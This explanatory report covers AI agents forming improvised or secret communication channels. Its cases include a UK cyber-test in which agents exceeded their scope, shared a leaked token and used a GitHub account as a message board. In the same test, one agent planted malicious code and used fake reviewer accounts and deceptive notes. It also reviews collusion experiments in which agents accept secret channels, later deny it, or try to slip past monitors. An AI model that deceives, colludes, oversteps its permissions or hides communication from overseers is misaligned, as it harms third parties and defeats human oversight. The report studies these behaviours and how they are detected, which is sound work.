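The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can hack by running them as agents on simulated networks. From July 25 to 28, 2026, some of its agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models, including 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, nine of Mythos 5 and one of Sol.

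UK AISI had given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not have to escape to get online. It had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and UK AISI says that later agents found and used them. According to *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of the institute's technical report by the company Chaos Labs, a Mythos 5 agent posted an access token, which works like a password, in a public note. Agents in separate runs found the token, took control of the same GitHub account and used a shared repository (a folder for code) as a message board.

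This is good evidence that information passed between runs and changed what agents did. The agents couldn't have used that account without the token, though similar agents might all think of searching GitHub independently. The evidence of two-way communication is weaker than for OpenAI's July board, because neither UK AISI's summary nor Chaos Labs quotes a request with its reply.

It is less clear whether the agent meant to share its token. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says the agent deliberately leaked its login details so others could reuse them, and later wrote instructions for coordinating. Chaos Labs says only that the agent "exposed" the token. The instructions show that the agent eventually wanted others to use the account, but it could have first posted the token by accident.

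UK AISI describes the agents as "being assessed simultaneously" but also says that "subsequent" agents used the accounts. Both could be true if the runs overlapped. If the first run had already ended, its messages could help later agents but not start a conversation, because the agent that wrote them could no longer answer questions, correct misunderstandings or learn anything from its readers.

A Sol agent in another run also recovered the token and used the account, according to Chaos Labs. One company's agent had therefore used something that another company's agent left behind. The Sol agent then connected its tools to the internet through public networking services. iTnews reports that four Mythos 5 runs did the same independently, so this may be an obvious approach to the task and is not evidence that the Sol agent was following a Mythos 5 agent's example.

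UK AISI's staff did not notice the message board while agents were using it. A security alert on July 28 led them to a different run, and they found the board when they reviewed all 122 runs. It was on a public website, so it was secret only in that the people in charge did not know about it.

It is harder to say whether the agents broke a rule by leaving messages. According to Chaos Labs, the agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack but did not explain how they could use the public internet. The institute meant the runs to be independent but had not blocked the agents from reaching the same website.

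Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. Many agents on OpenAI's July board were in a similar situation. However, UK AISI says faulty instructions can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because some agents took them even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### One agent with two accounts

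In the most serious part of the incident, a single Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to support the change. It wrote both sides of what looked like a conversation between two parties, with one account claiming to have reviewed the code and another thanking it for "the independent verification".

Willison (2026) describes the reviewer as "a second agent", although the passage he quotes from the technical report refers to a second account. Anyone who saw only the GitHub page could make the same mistake. The transcript settles the question because it shows which run wrote each comment. Similarly, different names on the German wiki do not necessarily belong to different agents.

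The same agent left a fake message telling the next AI agent that the project had approved its change. Because the message was meant to trick its reader, it belongs with the agent's attempts to deceive the project's maintainers and is not evidence that agents were working together.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, conflates the two parts of the incident when he writes that Anthropic agents "coordinated while pressuring an open-source maintainer". One agent pressured the maintainer, and the agent that posted the token was in a separate run.

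Chaos Labs's count of 212,840 messages in the 122 runs could easily mislead readers, because it covers all entries in the transcripts, very few of which can have been messages to other agents. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) focuses on the attempt to add malicious code, so the shared account has received less attention.

### Claude agents in arrangements that people designed

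Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also discusses a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Claude to break its work into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to other Claude agents. Many agents took part, but people designed the arrangement. The campaign shows that people can use groups of agents to get around safeguards, which is a different problem from agents seeking each other out without being told to.

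He also describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents shared a codebase but had conflicting instructions, such as to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to stop or shut down their rivals, and some resorted to sabotage. A shared workspace therefore doesn't make copies of a model cooperate if their tasks conflict.

### How common the behaviour is

The British case shows that improvised channels are not unique to OpenAI's models. It can't show how often other models make them.

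Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. This figure includes unsanctioned actions of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often agents sent messages. The nine runs also weren't independent, because some agents used accounts that another had left behind. One agent's decision to share a token could have added several runs to the total.

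The other five models had 44 runs between them and took none of the 19 actions. This is only mildly reassuring, because if each run had a 6% chance of an unsanctioned action, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing none in 44 runs. Each model also averaged only about nine runs, which is too few to conclude much about any one of them.

Training might explain why agents from two companies behaved in similar ways. OpenAI believes teaching its models to work with helper agents contributed to the messaging. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, but this is a guess. He says knowing more about Anthropic's training would help show how easily the behaviour arises. He considers the British incident less serious than OpenAI's.

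Counting published incidents is an even worse way to compare developers, because the public sees only what someone has looked for, found and disclosed. Suppose two companies each have ten cases a year. The first finds 60% of its cases and publishes half of those, while the second finds 20% and publishes a quarter of those. On average, the public will hear of three cases a year from the first company and one every two years from the second, so the more open company will look six times worse.

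A search designed to find something else can miss messages between agents, even if it is very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts it had overlooked.

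Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The review found no other incidents as severe as the first four. This is useful evidence about break-ins, but the scan could miss a note on a company's internal server, which might contain no public web address, and a harmless request for help would not count as a severe incident.

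The known cases also come from unusual settings. UK AISI tested its agents with safety filters off and gave them a difficult hacking challenge. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. In August, it was checking its past tests for behaviour it might have missed. To estimate how common improvised channels are, developers would need to search random samples of ordinary runs for messages to other agents and publish how many they searched, even when they found nothing.

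## News stories about secret AI languages and societies

Stories about machines communicating secretly were popular long before the message boards of 2026 became known. Four spread especially widely, and in all four, people had set up the channel. They concerned Facebook's negotiation bots in 2017, the GibberLink voice demonstration in 2025, and, in 2026, the social network Moltbook and the slang that agents used in simulated towns run by the company Emergence AI.

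| Story | Who set up the channel | Could people read the messages? | The mistaken step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's bots | Researchers | Yes, though some made no sense as English | From unreadable to secret |
| GibberLink | Two programmers | Yes, with free software | From designed to spontaneous |
| Moltbook | An entrepreneur | Yes, on a public website | From proposing to doing |
| Emergence AI's towns | The company | Yes, though reviewers struggled with many of them | From jargon to code |

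### Facebook's negotiation bots

The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported that two bots had drifted away from English while learning to bargain, and that the researchers had adjusted the model. Within weeks, the story was that frightened engineers had shut down an AI that had invented a secret language. One much-reprinted line from a bot, "balls have zero to me to me to me", looked to some readers like a cipher.

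The story was based on *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper about building bots that could negotiate with people in English. Two bots had to split five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own values for the items, which the other couldn't see, and both scored zero if they reported different deals at the end.

The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Then one bot practised against another, and reinforcement learning made its wording more or less likely depending on the points it won. Roughly, each word received this much credit:

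credit = 0.95^d × (score − average score)

Here d is the number of words between that word and the end of the conversation. If a bot scored 8 when the average was 6, its last word got a credit of 2, and a word ten places earlier got about 1.2. The formula rewards any wording that preceded a good deal, grammatical or not.

If only one bot is learning, using English still earns it points, because the other bot learned from human conversations and responds to English. If both are learning, they can get used to each other's odd phrasing, and a phrase that both treat the same way may earn as many points as a proper sentence. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, gave the press the example of a bot repeating "the" five times to ask for five of an item.

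Lewis and colleagues found that updating both bots "led to divergence from human language". Bots that only understood each other were no use for a project about negotiating with people, so the researchers kept the second bot fixed and gave the first another round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. These changes ended the drift. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts that Batra worked hard to correct the story that the bots were shut down in a panic.

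The new set-up worked fairly well. The finished bots negotiated with people who had been led to expect a human partner, and few of those people seemed to realize they were negotiating with a bot.

The researchers could read every message, but it is less clear whether the strange ones meant anything. Lewis and colleagues mention the drift only briefly and report no test of what the altered messages conveyed. One test would be to scramble the messages and see whether the bots reached worse deals. If they didn't, the altered messages probably conveyed little.

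The paper does report deception, but in ordinary English. Some bots pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. An overseer who looked only for gibberish would have missed this, because spotting the trick required knowing how much the bot valued each item.

What remains true is that training for a reward can pull messages away from English when nothing holds them there.

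### GibberLink

In February 2025, a video showed two AI voice agents on a call about booking a hotel for a wedding. After establishing that both were AIs, they stopped speaking and began exchanging electronic chirps. Many people who shared the clip presented it as two machines switching to their own secret language.

Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, two software engineers, built the demonstration at a hackathon in London. They gave both agents software for producing the chirps and instructed them to switch to it if they identified the other speaker as an AI, and otherwise to keep speaking English. The agents had to judge when to switch, but they didn't invent the sounds or come up with the idea of using them.

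The chirps came from ggwave, a free program by Georgi Gerganov that sends text as sound. It splits the text into four-bit chunks, each with 16 possible values, and assigns a tone to each value. It plays six tones at once, each from its own set of 16 frequencies (96 in total), so it sends 24 bits at a time, enough for three ordinary letters. The receiver identifies the tones and converts them back into text.

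The sounds encoded plain English text, which anyone could recover by playing the video into ggwave's public web page. They were hard to follow by ear because, like a fax machine's screech, they carried data encoded as sound.

The protocol carries about 8 to 16 characters a second, which is at best slightly faster than a person speaking 150 words a minute, or about 15 characters a second. It more plausibly saved computing, because the agents no longer had to generate and recognise speech.

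GibberLink shows how easily a developer can give agents a channel that a human listener can't follow. A supervisor would need a recording and a decoder to understand it, plus a key if the developer had added encryption.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Screenshots of its stranger posts soon spread beyond the site. NDTV's *AI Agents Seek Private Communication, Raising New Governance Concerns* reported that agents had "publicly proposed" private, encrypted channels for talking to one another.

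"Proposed" was a careful word, but "seek" in the headline implied a desire behind the post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht set up the site, and most of its early agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a person's own computer and accounts. That person writes the agent's instructions and can tell it what to post, so it is hard to say whose desire it would have been.

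Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open. The database listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per person. The site had no way to check that a poster was an AI. The open database also let outsiders edit posts, so even a real post under an agent's name might not have contained the agent's words.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, looked into the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He linked two of them to people marketing messaging apps for AI agents and concluded that the third showed a post that did not exist. Other agents may well have suggested encrypted channels on their own, but these screenshots are poor evidence that they did.

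Studies of the wider site also found a good deal of human influence. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents acting on their own from agents steered by people. OpenClaw agents normally check the site at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. None of the viral episodes Li examined clearly began with an agent acting alone. The method is indirect, though, and can't distinguish a person who wrote a post from one who only told an agent to post something.

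David Holtz studied Moltbook's first few days and found that more than nine in ten comments received no reply and about a third of messages were copies of others. The agents seem to have mostly posted without engaging with each other, rather than making plans together.

There appears to be no published evidence that agents on Moltbook built and used an encrypted channel. A post alone would not show that they did. An investigator would need to find the software and some encrypted messages, just as METR found published keys and signed messages on OpenAI's July board.

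Moltbook's agents used private messages, a feature the site provided. Wiz found about 4,000 of these conversations stored without encryption in the open database, where strangers could read them while the flaw lasted.

A proposal can still matter, because it shows that a model can produce the idea, whether or not a person prompted it, and because another agent with the right tools might act on it. But language models are trained on a lot of science fiction and many discussions of online privacy, so an agent can write such a post without intending to carry it out.

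### The slang in Emergence AI's towns

The September 2026 story had a better basis than the one about Moltbook because its agents did develop some expressions of their own. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that up to half of the messages were unintelligible. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) warned that human oversight was at risk. The full headline of *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (Fernández de Lis, 2026), in Argentina's *La Nación*, said the agents had invented the language "to leave humans out".

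These stories came from Emergence World, a simulation in which agents live together in a town for weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues argue in *Emergence World* (2026) that most tests of agents resemble exams and are too short to show how behaviour drifts. The agents have more than 120 tools and three kinds of memory, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a separate study of rules in simulated societies.

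In the first season, Emergence AI ran five towns of ten agents each. According to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, every town had the same roles, such as engineer and conflict mediator, and the same rules against theft, violence and deception. Only the models differed. The Grok town lost all ten agents within four days, while the Gemini town kept all ten. *Guardrails Between Agents* concludes that the same start can lead to very different societies depending on the model. That may be right, but with one town per model, some of the difference could be luck.

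The slang came from the second season. SmarterArticles reports that this season had 80 agents in eight towns and ran for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model and the eighth mixed them. (The *La Nación* article's summary says that ten models lived together, which apparently confuses models with the ten agents in each town.) This time the agents also had a central bank and a reputation system. Emergence didn't ask them to invent expressions or reward them for doing so.

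The company provided the channels and kept the messages, so its staff had access to the conversations throughout, though they may not have understood them. SmarterArticles reports that in the first days of the runs, human reviewers couldn't follow about 55% of messages from Gemini agents, 50% from OpenAI's, over 40% from Claude and 20% from DeepSeek. Messages from agents running on Qwen and Mistral remained broadly readable.

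These percentages are hard to interpret without a sample of human work chat rated by the same reviewers, which would show how much of the difficulty was peculiar to AI. Someone who started reading a busy engineering team's group chat halfway through a project would also fail to follow many of the messages. The percentages were already high within days, before the agents had much shared history, so part of the difficulty may come from how each model writes.

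The reviewers' difficulty reading the agents also doesn't match the agents' use of slang very well. Mistral agents were among the easiest to read, yet they produced the most repeated phrase in the coverage, "the ledger remembers". The phrase, a warning that others would judge an agent by its past conduct, appeared more than 5,000 times. If all of those uses came from the ten agents in the Mistral town, each agent wrote it about 31 times a day on average. A phrase used that often conveys very little, and its meaning is easy to guess in a town that keeps reputation scores.

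Reporters could explain most of the other terms too:

| Expression | Model | Reported meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "name-first" | Claude | Putting one's own name to a claim and taking responsibility for it |
| "clean null" | OpenAI's | A checked absence of evidence, treated as a result |
| "forge-smith" | DeepSeek | An agent that makes tools for others |
| "cold read" | Mixed town | A check by someone with no stake in the outcome |

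These meanings make some of the strangest sentences fairly clear. For example, a Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A "cold hand" is an independent reviewer, so the paper had improved with each of three independent reviews. Tech Times UK printed this explanation under its headline about codes that humans can't understand.

Other sentences were harder to explain. A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for holding on to money or goods, but Tech Times UK found the rest hard to interpret. Baronchelli (2026) notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that some of the agents' technical jargon did not clearly refer to anything, so such a sentence may be hard to interpret because it has little meaning, rather than because it hides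 a secret.

Baronchelli, who has spent two decades studying how groups settle on shared words, finds the new expressions unsurprising. Agents that meet repeatedly and remember earlier exchanges can save effort, as people do, by using a short name for something they would otherwise have to describe again. But Baronchelli points out that Emergence ran each town only once, so nobody knows how reliably such slang would reappear.

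SmarterArticles adds that Emergence had published its configuration files but not the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check how it had chosen the terms or judged which messages were unreadable. A count of 1,472 uses of "cold read" shows that the phrase was common, but not how many agents adopted it from others or how many would have written it anyway because the model already tended to use it.

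Later research supports the general picture. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), Baronchelli and colleagues tracked newly coined names across 2.56 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. In the towns, the names that caught on within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, as workplace jargon does. Less reassuringly, when one town tried to write to something outside its simulation, a burst of new names followed. The timing suggests that agents may coin names quickly when they take up a new project, including one that their developers might want to stop.

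None of this supports the motive in *La Nación*'s headline. Baronchelli states that the Emergence agents "have not been shown" to hide their conversations deliberately. A Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage, 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, reports that agents tried to conceal some of their activity after Emergence introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. It lists this next to the hard-to-follow language, so a reader could easily assume that the agents used the language to conceal their activity. But agents can use baffling jargon without hiding anything, and they don't need it to hide what they are doing, since Facebook's bots did so in clear English.

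An experimenter could test whether a message that reviewers couldn't follow was jargon or a code by showing it to someone who had read the town's earlier conversations. If that person could work out what it meant, it was jargon. If the agents that received it acted on information that nobody could recover even with the full history, a code would become a more serious possibility. The published accounts describe no such result.

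Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) has a more accurate headline than most, and the difficulty it describes is a real problem for oversight. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, described it as the difference between being able to observe agents and being able to understand them. The second season involved more than 850,000 calls to the models. At ten seconds per call, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to look through the output, and ten seconds isn't long enough to learn what a term like "cold hand" means.

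## Experiments that give agents a private channel

Controlled experiments can show what effect a private channel has, which the stories about Moltbook and Emergence AI's towns could not. But as with Google DeepMind's mathematics agents, researchers create the channel, and the agents decide only whether and how to use it.

### Accepting a secret tool

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret channel and told them plainly that it was unfair, but most agents still accepted it.

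The main setting was Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing game. Each round has a target rank, such as kings. Each player gets five cards: two of the target rank, two others and a joker, which counts as any card. On its turn, a player puts down one to three cards face down and claims they all match the target. Only the next player can challenge the claim. If the claim was false, the bluffer loses; otherwise, the challenger does. The loser fires an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers and leaves the game if it goes off.

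Players earn two points for catching a bluff, correctly leaving an honest claim alone, or getting rid of all their cards unchallenged. The player with the most points at the end wins. Two players who agree never to challenge each other can each bluff safely whenever the other plays next.

The offer described a channel, provided by the game's designer, that other players could not see. It included a suggestion to use the channel to "fight against other players" and ended by calling it unfair to them. An agent could refuse without penalty. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the channel opened only if the partner accepted a separate invitation. A second tool gave the pair secret strategy hints instead of messages.

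Zeng and Rudzicz made each offer 500 times to each of four small models and 100 times to each of eight larger ones. Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. The models that accepted may still have recognized the unfairness, since GPT-4.1 acknowledged it in 36 of the 40 explanations that the researchers collected.

The instruction to maximise points and survival explains part of this. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, but it still accepted the channel every time.

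The two models that refused often changed their answer when the offer used neutral wording. So did three of four newer models:

| Model | Offers of each kind | Accepted an "unfair" channel | Accepted a neutrally described channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 0% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 0% | 100% |
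| Claude Opus 5 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The neutral offer kept the statements that other players couldn't see the messages and didn't know about the tool. It left out the word "unfair" and the references to fighting other players and to the designer.

Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an offer labelled unfair might still accept the same tool under another description. This is a useful warning for safety tests, because anyone who wanted agents to collude would be unlikely to label the tool unfair. But the label also gives the agent information about the rules. Nothing in Liar's Bar forbids private talk, so an agent that refuses a channel only when told it is unfair may be sensibly relying on what it was told.

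The percentages also look more precise than they are. The four small models accepted all 4,000 offers, which suggests that repeating one prompt 500 times is closer to running one test than 500. Small changes in context could affect the results much more than repetition does. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the neutral channel in all 50 trials when the prompt didn't mention an evaluator, and in none when it did, even if the prompt said the evaluator could not see the decision.

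Some agents later denied having accepted the channel. Zeng and Rudzicz asked agents that had accepted a neutrally described tool whether they had done so. When the observer could see only the agent's answer, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time and Claude Opus 5 never did. GPT-5.6 Sol denied it in two of 15 cases, and in six of 15 when admitting it carried a points penalty. But Sonnet 5 usually denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials are weak evidence that it was hiding collusion in particular. They are still a good reason to check an agent's decisions instead of asking about them.

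### What the allies gained

To see how agents used the channel, Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open models play one another. They ran three series of 50 games in which they offered the channel at game 20, and compared these with series that had no secret tool. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B became allies.

| Average per game | Channel series, before game 20 | Channel series, from game 20 | No-tool series, before game 20 | No-tool series, from game 20 |
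|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chances to challenge that the allies took | 97.6% | 30.7% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Allies' score | 10.33 | 31.80 | 8.36 | 8.65 |
| Other players' score | 2.99 | 3.06 | 3.90 | 3.89 |

The allies' scores tripled, and nothing similar happened without the channel. This is strong evidence that the alliance changed how they played. However, agents carried their impressions of one another from game to game, so the sample is closer to three long runs than to 150 separate games.

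Some of the gain may have come from challenging less. These players bluffed about half the time. At that rate, challenging a claim earns two points half the time and loses one point the other half, for an average of 0.5, and it risks elimination. Leaving it alone earns two points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. The allies had been challenging almost every claim, so they would probably have scored better by challenging less even without a partner. A fair test would include another pair that was told to challenge less but had no channel.

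It is also unclear whether the allies hurt anyone in Liar's Bar. Zeng and Rudzicz count behavior as collusion only if the allies gain and the victims lose. As evidence that the other players lost, they cite an average of 3.06 points with the channel, compared with 3.89 in the series without it. But those players were already averaging 2.99 before the channel opened, so the channel apparently made little difference to them.

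The second game, Cleanup, had almost the opposite result. Two agents with a private channel badly harmed the others but didn't clearly benefit themselves. In the game, four agents collect apples on a grid, and the apples stop growing unless someone cleans a river. Agents can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. After two of them got the channel, the other two's average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32, while the allies' average fell from 6.79 to 5.87. The allies sometimes froze a rival instead of taking an apple right next to them.

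### What the keyword counts measure

Zeng and Rudzicz also analysed 1,869 messages that the allies exchanged in 31 games of Liar's Bar. They counted a message as revealing cards if it matched patterns such as "my hand" or "I have" followed by a card. By this count, 79.6% revealed cards, 73.7% promised not to challenge the partner, and 73.6% named a player to target.

These figures are good evidence of what the allies wrote about, but weaker evidence that they coordinated well. One ally told the other that it held three aces, a queen and a joker, a hand that players are never dealt in this game. This counts as revealing cards even though the cards were wrong. In another message, the agent called Luke agreed to "take down Lily and Luke", apparently naming itself as a target. The search for targets matched any of the four players' names, so it would count this message too.

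The search could also miss things, because it matched only the wording on its list. Zeng and Rudzicz acknowledge this and add that some patterns match words the agents may have copied from the tool's description.

The nearly 1,900 messages seem to come from only one of the three series, since each series had 31 games from game 20 onwards. They also all come from one pair of models, so they can't show how other pairs would use the channel.

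Zeng and Rudzicz write that no prompt asked for the promises not to challenge, but the invitation they print for the hint tool requires the partner to promise to "never challenge" the other agent's plays and to protect its bluffs. They say the invitation to the channel had the same structure, with changes to the tool's name and benefits. If the promise stayed in, at least one ally had agreed to it before sending any message. The invitation also describes the alliance as a way of "ensuring your source code survives", which puts quite strong pressure on the agent to accept an optional offer.

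The allies clearly used the channel, and their play changed in the way their messages described. The experiment is much weaker evidence that they came up with the plan themselves.

### Regret as a measure of collusion

Nakamura and colleagues tested agents that were supposed to cooperate. In one of their settings, each agent represents a software engineer and chooses one task from a shared list. The agents have different skills, so a task that is easy for one may be hard for another. They discuss their plans on a public channel before choosing. The group earns points for completing tasks, with extra for urgent ones, and loses points if two agents pick the same task.

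The researchers measured the group's performance by its regret, the difference between the best score it could have achieved and the score it got. If four agents could have earned 20 points together but earned 15, their regret is 5.

Regret alone doesn't show collusion, since agents can also lose points through bad planning. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also compared the allies' losses with the other agents'. For each agent, they calculated how many more points it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average of this number for the other agents minus the average for the allies. For example, if two allies could not have earned more, and the other two agents could each have earned 2 points more, the coalition advantage is 2.

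This measure can miss collusion. If the allies agree to claim the two easiest tasks and the other agents choose the best remaining ones, no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage would be zero, even though the allies arranged the outcome to suit themselves. The group's overall regret might still show a loss, but it wouldn't show which agents caused it.

Still, regret has a major advantage over counting messages, because it depends on what agents did. Messages about plotting against colleagues change an agent's regret only if they lead some agent to choose differently.

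### Talking about collusion and doing it

Nakamura and colleagues compared three versions of the same tasks. In the control version, all the agents shared one public channel. In the unprompted version, two of them also had a secret channel, but their instructions did not suggest colluding. In the prompted version, the researchers told those two that they belonged to a secret coalition and must maximise its joint reward. They tested 19 models on the same ten randomly generated problems in each version, with two runs per problem.

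GPT-5.4 read the conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. Compared with the control version, the results were:

| Change from the control version | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose coalition advantage rose at all | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues say that most models tend to collude when given a secret channel. The increase in 11 of 19 models is weak support for this claim. If the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 would go up about 32% of the time. Among the prompted agents, 15 of 19 went up, and the chance of at least that many under the same assumptions is about 1%.

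A better test, in the paper's appendix, compares the size of the changes across all 19 models. A neutral secret channel raised the average collusion rating by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. It raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. The unprompted agents' talk looked more like collusion, but they did not reliably gain from it.

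Even the agents' messages may have been fairly innocent. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent tells another which task it is taking, recommends a different one and suggests that they "avoid duplicates", as a good colleague would. One of the rating scales gives 2 points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were colluding.

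GPT-5.4's ratings seem reasonable. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and its ratings matched theirs about as well as theirs matched one another's, although agreement was only moderate on the harder questions.

GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Its coalition advantage rose a lot in a test of ten problems, so the researchers extended the test to 50. The average rise was 2.18, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 4.30. They call the result exploratory because they chose the model for its high score. The 50 problems apparently include the ten that made it stand out, which would tend to exaggerate the effect.

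Prompted agents often planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions. Two allied agents running Kimi K2 gained little even when they could choose tasks before everyone else, so the small gain was not just a result of other agents taking the best tasks first. Kimi K2 agents gained a larger advantage when simply told to maximise the coalition's reward than when told to deceive and manipulate the others.

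Across the 19 models, the relationship between the rise in a model's collusion rating and the rise in its coalition advantage was slightly negative, but too weak to distinguish from chance. An overseer who ranked the models by how suspicious their conversations sounded would therefore learn little about which ones had gained coalition advantage.

A coalition's success also depended on what its members controlled. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

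Reading the secret channel worked well against prompted collusion. Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read it and report any coordination between the allies on the public channel. In 40 paired tests with GPT-5.4-mini, coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the researchers gave the monitor the channel to read, whereas OpenAI's security team did not know where the July board was for most of the time it was active.

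The comparison can't show that secrecy caused the changes, because a second channel gives the two agents more room to talk as well as more privacy. A fairer control would give them an extra channel that everyone could read.

### Private messages in a market

In Lech Mazur's trading simulation, three buyers and three sellers can exchange private messages. Sellers could use these messages to agree to keep prices up, which would be price-fixing, but a message from a seller to a buyer may be ordinary haggling. Counting private messages is therefore not enough to identify price-fixing.

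Here too, what agents say can differ from what they do. Suppose three sellers agree to charge 60 for something that usually sells for 50. Each can then win more customers by quietly charging 58. If all three do so, the agreement has raised the price by 8, even though every seller broke it. If they keep undercutting one another until the price is back to 50, the agreement has had no effect on the price, even if their messages sound conspiratorial.

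Sellers may be able to coordinate through the prices they offer, even without private messages. The useful comparison is therefore between prices in the same market with and without those messages.

### Finding a partner when everyone can read the channel

In the experiments with secret channels, agents either chose their partner from a list or had one assigned. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) studies an earlier step, in which agents with a hidden goal must find each other on a channel that everyone can read.

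In one experiment, three, five or seven agents played an engineering team planning a payment system. Two were "schemers", who each knew their own role but not whether there was another schemer, or who it was. The rest were ordinary colleagues told to report suspicious behaviour. Every agent posted one public message per round, for up to 15 rounds. Each schemer could privately name a partner once, and the pair succeeded if they named each other.

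All the agents in a trial used the same model. The researchers told the schemers what to achieve and, in one of the two versions, also gave them general guidance on how to do it. They ran 30 trials for each combination of model, group size and version. The table lists the success rate without guidance first, then the rate with it.

| Agents on the channel | Expected from guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
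|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 70%, 93% | 0%, 90% | 0%, 43% |
| 5 | 6% | 43%, 57% | 0%, 83% | 0%, 13% |
| 7 | 3% | 37%, 60% | 0%, 60% | 0%, 3% |

The guessing rates assume that each schemer picks one of the other agents at random. With three agents, each schemer has a one in two chance of picking correctly, so both pick correctly one time in four.

Without guidance, Gemini clearly beat chance, while Claude and GPT-5.1 did worse than guessing. With only 30 trials, Gemini's true success rate with three agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. Judging by their private notes, Claude seems to have held back to avoid detection, and GPT-5.1 seems to have mostly waited for the other schemer to reveal itself.

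Claude's jump from 0% to 90% with guidance shows how much instructions can matter. The unguided test alone would have suggested that Claude couldn't find a partner, and the guided test alone might have suggested that it readily would. The unguided result is better evidence of what Claude does by itself, and the guided result is better evidence of what someone could get it to do.

No ordinary colleague reported a schemer. Separate monitors also read the public messages, some of them judging only after they had the whole conversation. When Kaushik and colleagues set the monitors to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary agents, the monitors caught between 17% and 45% of the pairs that Gemini had formed without guidance. Monitors told what kinds of signals to look for caught between 27% and 54%.

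A monitor might recognise collusion and still not act. In a separate game, one agent proposed taking money from a victim, and a second agent could punish the proposer. The second agent recognised most indirect proposals as attempts to collude, but it punished them less than direct ones because the proposer could deny what it meant. Making monitors better at interpreting messages wouldn't be enough to fix this, because somebody would also have to decide how many innocent agents a monitor may flag.

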